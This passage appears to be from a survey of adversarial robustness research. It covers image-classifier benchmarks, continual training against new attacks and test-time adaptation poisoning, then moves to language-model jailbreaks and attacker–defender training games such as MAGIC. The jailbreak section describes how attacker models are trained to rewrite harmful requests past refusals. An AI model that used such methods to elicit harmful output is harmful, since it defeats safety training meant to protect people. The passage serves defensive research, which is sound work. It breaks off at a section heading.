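The benchmark's score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over the eight core attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues set three strengths for each attack. They report results mainly for the middle one, after a human study to check that the images keep their meaning. The table's last column gives the lowest accuracy against any one attack, an upper bound on union accuracy.

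| Network | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, $4/255$ | Mean of 8 (UA2) | Lowest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ noise of $8/255$ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ noise of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B, $\ell_\infty$ noise of $4/255$ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
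| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The best network, DINOv2, is a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has no resistance to $\ell_\infty$ noise, yet its mean is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise. Resistance to $\ell_\infty$ noise therefore predicts the mean poorly when the networks differ in architecture and training data. The mean is low for all of them, and even DINOv2 classifies fewer than three in ten attacked images correctly.

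### What raised the score

Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the one trained on $\ell_2$ noise beat the one trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise by about four points, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the baseline. The whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, against which the $\ell_2$ network had 39.7% accuracy and the $\ell_\infty$ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the $\ell_2$ network averaged 10.2% and the $\ell_\infty$ network 10.4%. One possible reason is that JPEG's frequency transform roughly preserves the $\ell_2$ length of a change, so the JPEG attack may resemble the noise the $\ell_2$ network was trained on.

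Some training methods that use no adversarial examples also helped. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly in a new normalisation layer and in learning from unlabelled images before it learns the labels. At three sizes, from about 28 million to 198 million parameters, V2 scored 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1%, while V1 scored 5.1%, 9.7% and 10.6%. Data augmentation had smaller effects. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 6.1%.

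Combining augmentation with adversarial training worked better than either alone. PixMix is an augmentation method that blends training images with patterns such as fractals. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix alone scored 15.0%, adversarial training alone with $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius $4/255$ scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%. The combination also had clean accuracy two points higher than adversarial training alone, which is unusual because increasing robustness normally lowers clean accuracy. At radius $8/255$, adding PixMix raised the benchmark score from 41.4% to 47.4%.

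Two methods from earlier sections also did well. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training scored 26.2%, or 29.5% with variation regularisation added, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on $\ell_p$ noise. The noise generator of Madaan and colleagues, trained for a union of $\ell_p$ balls, scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a jump from 21.4% for the best $\ell_p$ baseline, but they also list a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_2$ noise that scored 45.8%, about five points below the noise generator.

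### How MultiRobustBench scores a defence

Dai and colleagues designed MultiRobustBench around their game with knowledge sets. In 2023 it covered 16 networks and nine attack types: $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, two JPEG attacks, elastic distortion, StAdv, ReColor and LPIPS attacks. Each type has 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks, or 2,880 evaluations across the 16 networks. No network had trained on all of these attacks.

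The *competitiveness ratio* (CR) adapts the game's winning condition from error to accuracy. It divides the accuracy of a network $h$ against each attack $P$ by the best achievable accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$. The two leaderboards use the mean and the minimum of these ratios:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

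Suppose the best achievable accuracies against two attacks are 60% and 40%, and a defence reaches 45% and 10%. The ratios, as percentages, are 75 and 25, so the average score is 50 and the worst-case score is 25. In practice, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained specifically on that attack, so a larger network can score above 100.

The *stability constant* (SC) measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty $s(P)$ of an attack is the error of the ResNet-18 trained on it. The constant is

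$$\max_{P_1, P_2} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1) - \mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|},$$

where $P_1$ is an attack the defender knew about, $P_2$ is any other attack in the test, and their difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. If a known attack has difficulty 40% and an unknown one 42%, and the defence has 55% accuracy against the former and 35% against the latter, the constant is at least $20/2 = 10$. Lower is better.

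This measure is erratic when two attacks are almost equally difficult. If the difficulties in the example were 40% and 40.01%, the constant would be at least 2,000. One perceptually trained network has a constant of 5,823. With accuracy and difficulty in the same units, a constant that high means that two attacks differ in difficulty by less than 0.02 percentage points, which is two images in a test set of 10,000. There are also fewer pairs of attacks to compare when the defender knew about fewer attacks. The MultiRobustBench website advises using the constant only to compare defences with the same training attacks.

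### The gap between average and worst case

A wide ResNet trained with the noise generator on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise and on extra data had the highest average score, 67.76, with 88.9% clean accuracy. A network trained only on $\ell_2$ noise, with a million synthetic images added to its training data, came second at 65.44. A network trained with the noise generator but no extra data came third at 63.54. Extra data thus mattered about as much as training on more types of noise.

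The highest worst-case score was 3.30, for perceptual training with variation regularisation. Perceptual training alone scored 3.04. A score of 3.30 means that against some attack, the network was about one thirtieth as accurate as a modest ResNet-18 trained on that attack. Since the ResNet-18 can't exceed 100% accuracy, the network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10% right. Every network in the benchmark therefore did worse than guessing against at least one attack. Impossible attacks alone don't explain these low scores, because a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack was at least thirty times as accurate.

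Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best average ratio over the 20 attack strengths was 38.48 for elastic distortion and 50.35 for StAdv. Neither score came from one of the three networks with the best overall averages, so a defender who chose a network by its place on the main leaderboard would miss the ones that do best against these attacks.

Dai and colleagues then varied the training of perceptually trained ResNets to see what affects the scores:

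- **Model size.** ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher clean accuracy and higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. This differs from the ConvNeXt results on ImageNet-UA, where larger networks did better, but those networks had no adversarial training to overfit to.
- **Training length.** The average score rose over the course of training while the worst-case score fell. Elastic distortion caused the fall, since the worst-case score within every other attack type improved.
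- **Extra data.** A million synthetic images raised clean accuracy and the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

With extra data, the average score reached 69.14, but this isn't comparable with 67.76 because Dai and colleagues used weaker attacks in these experiments to save computation.

In December 2025, the benchmark's website still described the same nine attack types at 20 strengths, and only for CIFAR-10. It had added a column for computation, in petaFLOPs.

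### Accuracy under norms outside training

More recent work has returned to $\ell_p$ noise, with newer networks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten networks from the RobustBench list for $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius $8/255$. Averaged over several kinds of attack, their accuracy was 12.3 points below their $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. Under the worst kind, it was 23.5 points below. The weakest results came from $\ell_1$ noise. (The paper's abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but by the detailed results that gap is 11.2.)

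The true drop is probably larger. Talluri ran a single $\ell_1$ attack, at radii from 1 to 10, and does not state which radii the 23.5 points refer to. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used several attacks per norm and an $\ell_1$ radius of 12. The table gives its results for five CIFAR-10 networks, with the paper's labels.

| Network | Training noise | $\ell_\infty$, $8/255$ | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
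|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | $\ell_\infty$ | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| C10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| C11 | $\ell_2$ | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| C8 | $\ell_1$ | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| C9 | All three (MSD) | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

C19 is among the strongest networks against $\ell_\infty$ noise, but $\ell_1$ noise lowers its accuracy by 57 points. The study includes eleven CIFAR-10 networks that were trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise and had some robustness to it. On average, their $\ell_1$ accuracy was 51 points below their $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, a gap more than double Talluri's figure.

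C10 and C11 are both ResNet-18s from the same research team, so they give a fairly clean comparison of training noise. Switching from $\ell_\infty$ noise (C10) to $\ell_2$ noise (C11) lowered accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks by 13 points and raised it against $\ell_1$ attacks by 39. C11's lowest accuracy over the three norms was 43.6%, compared with 36.0% for C9, which was trained on all three. C9 is older and may differ from C11 in much besides the training noise, so this doesn't show that training on a union of norms is useless. But together with the second place of an $\ell_2$ network on MultiRobustBench, C11's result is better evidence for $\ell_2$ training as a baseline than the ImageNet-UA result that depends on JPEG.

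### Measuring the smallest successful perturbation

All these figures depend on the chosen radius. Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing one by using *minimum-norm attacks*, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The sizes of these perturbations give the accuracy at every radius. For example, if an attack needs perturbations of size 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to fool a network on four images, and the network already misclassifies a fifth image, accuracy is 40% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 0.8.

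Running several attacks gives a better estimate than running one, because the evaluator can keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. To decide how much computation to give each attack, Scionis and colleagues start with an empty ensemble. They repeatedly give more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack improves the estimated curves most per added query. They did this on 17 networks, stopping at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others.

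At the standard radii, the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under $\ell_2$ noise, on ten under $\ell_1$ noise and on five under $\ell_\infty$ noise. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network under $\ell_2$ noise of radius 3, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under $\ell_\infty$ noise, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

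The curves show that a ranking at one radius may not hold at others. At the standard $\ell_2$ radius, C19 is 11 points ahead of C9, but C9 overtakes it at larger radii. Under $\ell_2$ noise, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking as the radius varied. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$ noise.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing a radius by comparing the areas under the curves. The area under a network's curve equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools it on each image. Suppose fooling network A takes perturbations of 0.4 and 0.8 on two images, and fooling network B takes 0.6 and 0.5. An ideal network that matched the better one on each image would have values of 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.7. A's average is 0.6, so its Defense Optimality Index is $0.6/0.7 = 86\%$. B's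 average is 0.55, so its index is 79%. Under $\ell_2$ noise, C9 scores 60.4% on this index, just ahead of C19 at 59.5%.

The index has its own arbitrary element, because adding a better network to the pool lowers every other network's score. It also gives weight to robustness at large radii, which a defender may not care about. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks that use $\ell_p$ noise, so they don't measure robustness to elastic distortion or StAdv, the attacks against which defences are weakest on MultiRobustBench.

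### Figures that are easy to misread

Results that share the label "ImageNet, $\ell_2$" may not be comparable, because the attack radius varies widely and can be very small. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues test ImageNet networks with $\ell_2$ noise of radius $64/255$, or about 0.25, and report 50% to 59% AutoAttack accuracy for adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Scionis and colleagues use a radius of 3, about twelve times as large, and report accuracy between 1.0% and 31.3% for their ten ImageNet networks.

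Measures with the same name can also differ between papers. Talluri takes the terms "competitiveness ratio" and "stability constant" from MultiRobustBench but redefines both. The ratio is now a network's mean accuracy over norms divided by its own best single-norm accuracy, so a network with 10% accuracy under every norm gets a perfect score of 1, while one with 70%, 60% and 20% gets only 0.71. The constant is now the standard deviation of the accuracies.

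*Generalist++* reports a mean as its "union" accuracy, which can make the figure far too high. On CIFAR-100, its ResNet-18 trained on both norms had AutoAttack accuracies of 24.2% under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 38.3% under $\ell_2$ noise, so its union accuracy is at most 24.2%. The paper reports 33.8%, almost ten points higher. This is above even the 31.2% mean of the two AutoAttack accuracies, because it averages the $\ell_2$ AutoAttack accuracy with the 29.4% that the network reached under PGD, a weaker $\ell_\infty$ attack.

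An attack described as "unseen" can also closely resemble the training attacks. MultiRobustBench lists the share of its 180 attacks that each defender trained on, which is 11.6% for the perceptually trained networks. This share doesn't measure how many of the perturbations from the other 88.4% also fall inside the LPIPS set. ImageNet-UA provides separate attacks for tuning, so a defender doesn't need to choose settings on the test attacks, but a test attack can still resemble the training noise, as JPEG may resemble $\ell_2$ noise. Reporting results for each attack, rather than only a single average, makes such cases visible.

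## How can a deployed model be updated when a new attack appears?

Every network on MultiRobustBench did worse than random guessing against at least one attack, so a defender who keeps a classifier in use should expect to repair it. In *Position Paper*, Dai and colleagues extended the one-round game to let knowledge sets change over time, and called the new problem continual adaptive robustness.

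### A game with a clock

In this version, the attacker and the defender each have a knowledge set that can grow but never shrink. If researchers publish a new attack, both sets grow at once. If the defender's security team or an attacker finds it, only that side's set grows.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues defined the defender's goal more precisely in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Write $T(P)$ for the time when the defender discovers attack $P$. At time $t$, the defender knows the attacks $K(t) = \{P : T(P) \le t\}$, and the deployed network $h_t$ has the union loss

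$$\mathcal{L}(h_t, t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{P \in K(t)} \ell\big(h_t(P(x, y, h_t)), y\big).$$

If the defender discovered an attack within the last $\Delta t$, the grace period, this loss may be as high as $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$. Otherwise it must not exceed a lower limit, $\delta_{\text{known}}$.

Suppose the grace period is two days and the limits are 60% and 45% union error. An attacker finds StAdv a month before the defender does:

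| Day | Event | Attacker knows | Defender knows | Limit on the defender's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defender deploys the network | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 45% under $\ell_2$ |
| 10 | Attacker discovers StAdv | $\ell_2$, StAdv | $\ell_2$ | 45% under $\ell_2$ |
| 40 | Defender discovers StAdv | $\ell_2$, StAdv | $\ell_2$, StAdv | 60% under both |
| 42 | Grace period ends | $\ell_2$, StAdv | $\ell_2$, StAdv | 45% under both |

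The attacker can exploit StAdv for 32 days, but the grace period covers only the last two. Between day 10 and day 40, the defender meets the target even if StAdv fools the network on every image, because the loss includes only attacks the defender knows about. The 2024 game was stricter because it tested the network at all times against the attacks in the attacker's set. In this example, updating the network faster could shorten the exposure by at most two days, while detecting the attack earlier could shorten it by thirty.

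The definition also becomes lenient when new attacks appear often. If the grace period is two weeks and a new attack appears every ten days, the stricter limit never applies.

### Retrain everything, or change nothing

The defender can simply retrain from scratch on every known attack whenever a new one appears. This gives a good chance of meeting the stricter limit, but the old network stays in service while the new one trains. For four attacks on CIFAR-10, training with the MAX rule took 61 hours.

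The opposite policy is to deploy one broadly robust network, such as a perceptually trained one, and never change it. The defender then spends no time on updates but has to accept a high $\delta_{\text{known}}$, because even the best of these networks fail badly against some attacks.

Continual robust training is a compromise. The defender trains a network on the attacks known at the start, deploys it, and fine-tunes it briefly after each discovery. In the experiments, initial training lasted 100 epochs and each update lasted ten. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the attacks to train on during an update:

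- Use only the new attack.
- Run every known attack on each image and train on the most damaging result, as in MAX.
- Pick one known attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to the network's recent average loss under it. If the losses under three attacks are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, the probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%.

The third rule generalises the one Croce and Hein used for fine-tuning on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. It replays old attacks, as MAX does, but the computation per batch doesn't grow with the number of attacks. Neither rule requires storing altered images, because the defender can rerun the old attacks on the current network.

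Both initial training and fine-tuning can include the penalty on how far an attack moves the logits from those of the clean image. The bound behind the penalty suggests that the penalty should help a model keep its robustness to old attacks and gain robustness to new ones. To save time, the method estimates the logit distance with a single gradient step, using only the attack already chosen for the batch.

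### Forgetting earlier attacks

The main experiment used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The defender first knew only $\ell_2$ noise (radius 0.5), then discovered StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ noise (radius $8/255$) and ReColor, in that order. In the table, "replay" means picking one known attack per batch, and the last column gives union accuracy against the attacks discovered so far.

| Newest attack | Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | Union, known |
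|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | No penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 69.7% |
| | Penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 69.8% |
| StAdv | New attack only | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| | New attack only, penalty | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| | Replay | 84.7% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 51.1% | 48.1% |
| | Replay, penalty | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 55.8% |
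| $\ell_\infty$ | New attack only | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 8.0% |
| | New attack only, penalty | 88.7% | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% | 36.7% |
| | Replay | 85.1% | 67.3% | 48.1% | 33.4% | 62.5% | 29.0% |
| | Replay, penalty | 86.6% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.7% |
| ReColor | New attack only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| | New attack only, penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
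| | Replay | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| | Replay, penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut $\ell_2$ accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45%. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, a term from work on networks that learn several tasks one after another. With the penalty in both stages, $\ell_2$ accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%.

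At least 12 of the 24 lost points were avoidable, because replay without the penalty kept $\ell_2$ accuracy at 57.9%, with almost the same accuracy against StAdv. Some of the rest could reflect a conflict between robustness to the two attacks.

How much a network forgets also depends on the next attack. Fine-tuning only on $\ell_\infty$ noise brought $\ell_2$ accuracy back up to 70.5% but reduced StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%. After the last update, the network fine-tuned only on each new attack had 2.49% union accuracy. Adding the penalty raised this to 19.2%, adding replay instead raised it to 29.4%, and adding both raised it to 34.92%.

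In this comparison, the penalised network already had 48.2% accuracy against StAdv before training on it, so fine-tuning had less to change. To isolate the effect of the penalty during updates, the researchers first trained ImageNette networks without it, then fine-tuned them using replay, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised union accuracy for most of the 144 pairs of first and second attacks they tried, by as much as 8.66 points when Kaleidoscope followed StAdv, but it tended to lower clean accuracy. Penalties based on random noise, which worked well in initial training, reduced union accuracy for many pairs.

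Loss measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Over 25 epochs of fine-tuning from $\ell_2$ noise to StAdv with replay, the unpenalised network's loss fell on clean images but rose against the union of the two attacks. With the penalty, both losses fell.

### Did the updates pay off?

Continual robust training with replay and the penalty reached 34.92% union accuracy after 26.86 hours of training in total. MAX training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.44% after 61.09 hours. The difference in training time is larger for a classifier that is already deployed, because 17 of the 26.86 hours came before deployment and each update took about three hours.

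However, the penalty wasn't necessary for this result, since fine-tuning with MAX and no penalty reached 36.02% in a total of 26.75 hours over four stages. Its updates took longer as the list of attacks grew, at 4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours. Replay kept updates short by using only one attack per batch, and the penalty added 0.6 to 1.1 hours to each one. The penalty's clearest benefit is better protection before the defender discovers an attack. The initial network trained with the penalty had 31.27% union accuracy against all four attacks, while the one trained without it had almost none.

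If the defender had never updated the penalised initial network, the final union accuracy would have been that 31.27%, less than four points lower. The first update, which fine-tuned the network with replay and the penalty after StAdv was discovered, reduced accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ noise, the next attack to appear, from 34.0% to 15.4%. When $\ell_\infty$ noise appeared, the updated network had about 15% union accuracy against the three attacks, while the original had at least 31%. An update that helps the defender meet $\delta_{\text{known}}$ can therefore make it harder to meet $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ after the next discovery.

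The results also depend on the dataset and the order of the attacks. The researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and with a second attack sequence of $\ell_\infty$ noise, StAdv, ReColor and then $\ell_2$ noise. The table gives final union accuracies after ten epochs of fine-tuning per update.

| Dataset and first attack | Replay | Replay, penalty | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
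|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 29.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.2% | 38.2% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| ImageNette, $\ell_2$ | 36.3% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 55.3% |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 50.6% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 10.6% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 15.8% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

The sequence beginning with $\ell_\infty$ noise gave higher final union accuracy for every fine-tuning method on every dataset. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues leave open how to choose the first attack when the defender already knows several. Real defenders also can't choose the order in which later attacks appear.

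On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, training from scratch was best in every case, and in one case it beat replay with the penalty by almost 13 points. This suggests using fine-tuning as a stopgap. A defender could deploy a fine-tuned network within hours and replace it once a network trained from scratch is ready. It's unclear how well these results carry over to larger problems, since the CIFAR images are tiny and ImageNette has only ten classes.

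### Learning from captured images

Continual robust training assumes that the defender can run the new attack on any image. This is reasonable when researchers publish the attack's code. But if an attacker finds the attack first, as in the timeline, the defender may have only a few altered images from an incident. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues say that a defender in this position would need a monitoring system to detect the attack and reproduce it for training.

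*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) adapts a defence in stages, using little memory and a few examples of each attack. Its performance levels off as the number of attacks grows. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) creates substitutes for old training data instead of keeping it, and notes that retraining on all attacks together takes more resources as the sequence of attacks gets longer.

Another way to limit forgetting is to give each attack some weights of its own. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, start from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and keep its weights fixed. They add a set of small trainable modules, called "experts", and, for each attack, a new router that selects and weights the experts. At test time, another small network predicts which router suits the image. They train this network without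 old images, using artificial features sampled from the stored mean and spread of the features for each earlier attack.

After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, this method's accuracy ranged from 60.7% to 64.1% across the attacks, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best earlier method. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 75.9% compared with 71.5%. However, an attacker could try to send an image to the wrong router, as with Zhang and Wang's mixture of experts.

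Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, address the case where each new attack comes with only a few examples. Their method replays artificial features and describes each earlier attack by a mixture of several normal distributions. *Supplementary Materials for "Robustness Under Data Scarcity"* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet with ten attacks in a ten-example setting. Their method's accuracy ranged from 24.9% to 28.3% across the attacks, while no other method exceeded 25.2% against any of them.

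These results provide little evidence about new perturbation types, because the sequences consist mostly of different search algorithms, such as FGSM, iterated FGSM, and PGD, which usually search the same $\ell_\infty$ ball. Resisting a second algorithm on the same ball is a much smaller step than extending robustness from $\ell_2$ noise to StAdv.

Some of the figures also look doubtful. The supplement lists 55.8% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD at radius $16/255$, but only 27.7% at $8/255$. Swapped labels could explain this, but not why accuracy at each radius is higher with 50 steps than with 20. The supplement doesn't test attacks that adapt to the defence, leaving them for future work.

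### Updating on every input

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model without requiring the defender to discover an attack first. It adjusts the network to the unlabelled inputs it receives, typically by making the network more confident in its predictions. Researchers developed it for natural changes in the data, such as those caused by a new camera. In *Position Paper*, Dai and colleagues suggest studying whether it could also help against new attacks, but warn that attackers can poison the adaptation.

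Updating a model on the inputs it receives is dangerous because whoever submits the inputs also supplies the training data. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network is 60% confident it shows a dog. An update that increases this confidence reinforces the mistake and may spread it to later images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes attackers who use such updates to cause errors on particular inputs, which is harder to notice than pushing a whole class towards one label.

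*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tries to limit the damage by making several randomly altered copies of each input. It discards the least reliable copy and weights the rest by reliability. The attacker in its tests prepares adversarial examples in advance on a different model, so the tests don't cover attackers who design inputs to get past the reliability check.

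A method called TTC avoids poisoned updates by leaving the network's weights unchanged. Instead, it runs PGD on each incoming image to counteract a possible attack. But *AGC* (2026), which compares several test-time defences for models such as CLIP, points out that TTC must compute gradients for every prediction, which slows the classifier.

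## How do these games carry over to language models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. As with images, attackers keep finding methods that training didn't cover, but most of the definitions have to change when the input is text.

### What replaces the distance and the label

Researchers can measure how much noise an attack adds to an image's pixels, but they have no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests. Counting changed words is unreliable because a one-word change can reverse a request's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Training games therefore often let the attacker rewrite a request freely as long as its intent stays the same, and use another language model, called a judge, to check the intent. This check serves the same purpose as limiting image noise to a small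 radius, which is to keep only altered inputs that call for the same response as the original.

The goal also changes, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A classifier should keep the same label when its input changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge considers harmful.

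StrongREJECT, a common scoring method, scores a refusal as 0. For any other answer, a judge rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings minus 2, divided by 8. Ratings of 4 and 3 give $(4 + 3 - 2)/8 = 0.625$. Some papers report the mean score, and others report a success rate, the share of answers scoring above 0.5. If every answer scored 0.4, the mean would be 0.4 but the success rate would be zero.

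A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so papers also need to report how often a model complies with harmless requests, which is the counterpart of clean accuracy. XSTest, a common test, includes 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous. For example, a model might wrongly refuse to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

### Describing the attacks a defender anticipates

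The defender still needs some description of the attacks to train on, like the knowledge set in the image games. There are three common choices:

- A pool of known attack styles. This works like a list of noise types, and a new style may not be on the list.
- A second language model that writes the attacks, with a penalty for straying too far from a fixed reference model. This can produce styles that nobody listed, but favours text that the reference model might plausibly write.
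- Bounded changes to the model's internal activations. These are lists of numbers, so norms and PGD work again, but a change may not correspond to any real prompt.

### A game with two separate rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train an attacker and a defender at the same time. Each round starts with a request $s$ of a known class $c$, either harmful or harmless. The attacker $\rho$ rewrites it as $x$, and the defender $\pi$ replies with $y$. Their objectives are

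$$\max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\rho(x \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c,s)} \right],$$

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Each player has its own reward $R$ and its own penalty for diverging from its reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the attacker's penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$ for a rewrite that it is 20 times as likely to produce as its reference model is. The penalty keeps the attacker close to readable text. Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable attacks for separate filters to handle.

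The two rewards could simply be opposites, which would make the rewards zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it could win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. They instead reward the attacker for getting a real answer to a harmful request, or a refusal of a harmless one. This simplified example shows the rewards for a harmful request:

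| Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets the same reward whether the model produces nonsense or a harmful answer, so the reward doesn't steer it toward finding harmful answers.

In practice, the judge picks the better of two replies, or of two rewrites together with the replies they received, rather than assigning these numbers. A rewrite that changes the request's intent always loses to one that preserves it.

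### Improving in turn

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, treat the exchange as a sequential game, in which the defender sees the attacker's prompt before replying. In the same notation, they look for a pair of strategies satisfying

$$\pi^*(\cdot \mid x) \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, [R_{\text{def}}(x,y)] \quad \text{for every prompt } x,$$

$$\rho^* \in \arg\max_{\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\, [R_{\text{att}}(x,y)].$$

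The first condition covers every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since the defender can always refuse, a defender that meets this condition never gives an unsafe reply. But training can't check every prompt, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained model is safe.

A safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on 8,800 rewritten requests, made from 440 originals in 20 styles. They then alternate between training the defender and training the attacker, freezing one while the other improves.

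Each update compares several outputs for the same input. If four outputs earn rewards of 2, 2, −2 and −2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so training makes the first two outputs more likely and the last two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

The safety rewards in *MAGIC* are zero-sum, although the attacker also gets a separate reward for formatting its output correctly. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is safe, and another depending on whether it refuses or answers appropriately. If both amounts are 1, a harmful request gives the defender 2 for refusing and −2 for a harmful answer. A nonsense reply gives it $1 - 1 = 0$ if the judge labels the reply safe. The attacker receives the opposite amounts, so a harmful answer still earns it more than nonsense does. A zero-sum game can therefore avoid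 the problem that Paulus and colleagues describe if the defender's reward distinguishes between harmful answers and other bad replies.

### Does training the attacker help?

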